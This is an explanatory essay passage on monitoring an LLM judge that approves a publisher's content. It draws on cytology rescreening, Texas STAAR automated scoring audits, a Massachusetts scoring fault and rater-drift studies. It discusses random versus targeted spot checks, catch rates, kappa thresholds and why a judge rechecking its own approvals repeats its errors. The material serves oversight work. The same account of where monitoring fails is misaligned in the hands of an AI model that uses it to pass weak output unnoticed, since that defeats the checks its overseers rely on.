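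A rapid recheck of every negative smear would do slightly better in three months if it found half of the misses. A supervisor who investigated every technologist with 6 or more detected misses in a quarter would investigate 78% of the weak ones and 4% of the good ones.

The rapid look can also come first, as in Faraker and Boxer's study. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how the McGill University Health Center did this with 51,792 routine smears over 16 months. Up to 15 technologists took part, and most looked at about 20 slides a day, for 45 to 90 seconds each. The laboratory used the results to measure each person's catch rate. If the rapid look flags 100 smears that prove to be abnormal, and a technologist who doesn't know about the flags finds 90 of them, the catch rate on those smears is 90%. The figure is probably a little too high, because abnormal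 smears that are hard to spot are less likely to be among the 100.

A publisher could borrow this idea by having people grade a random sample of arriving items instead of approved ones. In an ordinary week, about 17 of 173 sampled arrivals would be bad, and the judge would miss 1.7 of them. If its catch rate fell to 70%, it would miss 5.2. Checking 173 published items would turn up similar numbers of missed items, 2 and 5.9 respectively. Sampling arrivals also lets the publisher measure the catch rate, which it can't do from published items alone, but reviewers would spend some of their time on items that are never published.

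### When one judge reads everything

A laboratory has to collect evidence on each technologist separately, whereas every spot check of an LLM judge adds to the evidence about the same judge. The publisher can therefore detect a given fall in the catch rate with far fewer total checks than a laboratory with 15 technologists. But a weak judge affects the publisher's whole output, while a weak technologist affects only the slides he or she reads.

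The rapid second look carries over less well to LLM judges. It works in a laboratory because the second person often notices what the first overlooked. If the publisher had the same judge recheck everything it had approved, the judge would mostly approve the same bad items again. A different model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Human readers' errors aren't fully independent either. Faraker and Boxer reviewed 62 smears that normal screening had missed over four years and found that the cells in them fell into three patterns. Some smears are evidently hard for many people. The difference between human and software readers is one of degree, but it matters a lot for anyone planning to replace human spot checks with a second software pass.

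One advantage of repeated errors is that finding one can lead to many others. In the earlier example, the judge began passing 400 items a week with the same kind of made-up claim. A 1% sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them in the first week, and the publisher can then search its whole output for the rest. When a laboratory finds a smear that a tired technologist missed, it has much less to search for.

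At least two Welsh laboratories also tested their rapid review by slipping in slides they knew to be abnormal. This seems worth copying wherever errors are rare. If only one negative smear in 600 is wrong, a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will report almost the same results as a careful one for weeks.

### How Texas chooses answers for people to score

Exam scoring is a closer match than cervical screening because a machine makes the first decision. Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state school tests (STAAR). Its developers train it for each question on answers that people have already scored, using measures of spelling, grammar, text complexity and meaning, so it differs from a general language model with a prompt. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people must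 rescore at least 25% of the answers, and their score is the one that counts.

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the results for 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts. Human scorers didn't see the engine's scores. The agency sent them answers for three reasons:

| Reason for human scoring | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 926,506 | 9.6% |
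| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Unusual words or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The engine estimated how likely its score for each answer was to match a human score, and answers in the bottom tenth by that estimate counted as low-confidence. The agency used two versions of the engine, one trained before the tests and one after, and a low estimate from either was enough, so more than 10% of answers counted as low-confidence.

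The next table shows how often the scores for short answers matched exactly, averaged over 16 questions.

| Answers | Two people agreed | Engine and final human score agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

A second reading changed the engine's score about twice as often on low-confidence answers (27.5%) as on random ones (12.9%), so sending low-confidence answers to people is an efficient way to correct scores. But most questions failed the agency's standards on those answers, and the agency would have badly misjudged the engine if it had looked only at them. The random draw gave it a fair estimate. Texas pays for both kinds of check and reports them separately, and a publisher with a limited budget could do the same on a smaller scale.

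The random sample contained nearly 39,000 answers per question. A sample of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about two percentage points for the overall rate of agreement. The agency had other uses for the rest, including retraining the engine and comparing groups of students. Every question passed the standards overall, but one question worth two points failed them for boys and for students still learning English.

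### What agreement Texas requires

For short answers, the engine has to meet three conditions:

- It agrees exactly with the final human score at a rate no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agree.
- Its quadratic weighted kappa is no more than 0.10 below the value for two people.
- Its average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

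QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores ÷ average squared difference if they were paired at random)

QWK is 1 when all scores match and about 0 when they match no better than chance. For essays, the agency requires a QWK of at least 0.70 and applies the same limit on average scores.

All 24 questions passed on the random sample. One grade 10 short-answer question came close to failing, with agreement 4.6 points below that of two people. On a smaller set that the agency had kept out of the engine's training, the same question failed with a gap of 7.1 points.

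Both tests probably make the engine look a little better than it is. About a quarter of the short answers in the random sample had been used to retrain it. The smaller set avoided that problem, but it came from data in which the two human scorers had mostly agreed, so its answers were easier to score than usual.

Exact agreement would be a poor standard for an approval gate, for the same reason as overall accuracy. If two people agreed on 95% of items, the catch rate of the publisher's judge could fall to 42.5% before the judge failed the Texas rule's requirement for exact agreement. Kappa would be a better standard. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 70%, the judge's kappa would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The two people's kappa would be 0.72, so the judge would narrowly fail the second condition.

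Texas can also fix faults before anyone sees the scores. Students took the spring 2024 tests between 7 and 19 April. A few days later, the agency retrained the engine on part of the random sample and rescored every answer with it. In The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, the agency says it pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores all the affected answers if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough. A publisher whose items go live within seconds has no time for such repairs before publication.

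David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told the newspaper that he worries about long-term monitoring: "People stop checking." As of July 2026, the latest automated-scoring study on the Texas Education Agency's list was for spring 2024. Its general technical reports may contain newer figures, but outsiders could judge the engine more easily if the agency published the same study every year.

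### A fault that a teacher found

In Massachusetts, software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people score 10% of them again. Every grade 10 essay gets both a machine score and a human one, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. New Jersey used to give every essay both kinds of score and have a second person score it if the two were far apart, but Government Technology reports that the state has since relied more on the software.

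In 2025, a temporary technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 Massachusetts essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem after the state had sent preliminary results to school districts. A district official reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she thought it deserved 6.

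If people had scored a random 10% of all the essays, their sample would have included about 140 of the faulty ones. In its explanation, the state doesn't say whether any faulty essays were rescored or whether a scorer reported a problem. Quite possibly some were, but too few to be noticeable in the averages. On the random sample of Texas essays, the engine's score for ideas differed from the final human score by two or more points on 7% to 13% of answers, depending on the question. At 7%, 75,000 essays scored by both would contain 5,250 such gaps even if the engine were working properly. Another 140 would raise the share to about 7.2%.

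A person who read the largest disagreements one by one would have been more likely to notice the fault, because an essay that gets 0 from the software and 6 from a reader needs an explanation. Sorting the disagreements by scoring time could also have helped, since a temporary fault may produce a cluster of them. For the same reason, a publisher should read every bad item its spot checks find, even in weeks when the count is normal.

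### Why requested rescores aren't a sample

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. In spring 2026 they made 64,489 requests for reading tests, almost three times as many as a year earlier, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). More than 13,300 scores went up.

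The success rate depended heavily on which tests a district sent. In Dallas, 34% of more than 5,100 tests received a higher score. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports changes in 144 of 597 tests (24%) from the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district, while only 3 of 60 from the Northside district reached a higher performance level.

None of these figures is an error rate, because districts pick the tests they think deserved higher scores. A rescore also can't lower a score, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), so ordinary disagreement between readers changes a score only when it helps the student. On the two-point questions in the 2024 study, two people gave different scores about 24% of the time. If either reader was equally likely to be more generous, about 12% of randomly chosen answers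 would get a higher score from a second human reading, even with no systematic error in the first.

People had given the original score in 42% of the cases where the score went up, although they score only about a quarter of the answers. They receive most of the difficult and borderline answers, so this does not show that they are less accurate than the engine.

In 2026, the agency also automatically rescored long answers by students who were one point short of the next performance level. This covers students for whom a single point matters most, but it misses those who were placed just above the line by mistake. Similarly, a publisher that rechecked only the items its judge had narrowly rejected would recover some good ones but find none of the bad ones already online.

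### When the human scorers drift

Human scorers can drift too. In Texas, educators agree on example answers for each score, and scorers must then pass a test on answers with agreed scores. Scorers in Massachusetts get two chances to pass. These tests show only that someone understood the standard at the start. During live scoring in Texas, a second person scores 25% of the short answers that go to people and all of the essays. This can reveal when two scorers apply different standards, but not when both have become stricter in the same way.

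Testing programmes can look for such shared drift by having current scorers regrade answers from an earlier year. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, compared the usual analysis of these regrades with one that accounts for how the old answers were chosen. Only the second was effective, detecting drift well with a false alarm rate somewhat below the intended limit. The choice between two types of test statistic made little difference.

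Selecting old items by their past grades can make reviewers' standards appear to have changed when they haven't. Suppose the invented publisher has current reviewers regrade 100 published items that reviewers once called bad and 100 that they called good. As in the earlier example, reviewers catch 90% of bad items and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, so nearly half of the first 100 were never bad. If new mistakes are unrelated to the old ones, the reviewers will flag about 47 of the first 100 and about 1 of the second. The number of items called bad falls from 100 to 48, even though the reviewers' standards are the same. A team that expected 100 would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become much more lenient.

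The publisher should compare the new total with 48, or use only items whose verdicts several people have settled. It could also draw the old items at random, whatever their first verdict, but then 200 regrades would produce only about 4 flags.

Drift among human scorers can spread to the scoring engine. Texas retrains its engine on the current year's human scores, so if scorers become stricter, the engine will too. The two would still agree as often as before, so their agreement rate would not show the change. A publisher that re-tunes its judge to match recent spot checks takes the same risk. To detect this drift, it needs some old items with settled verdicts that have not been used to train the reviewers or tune the judge.
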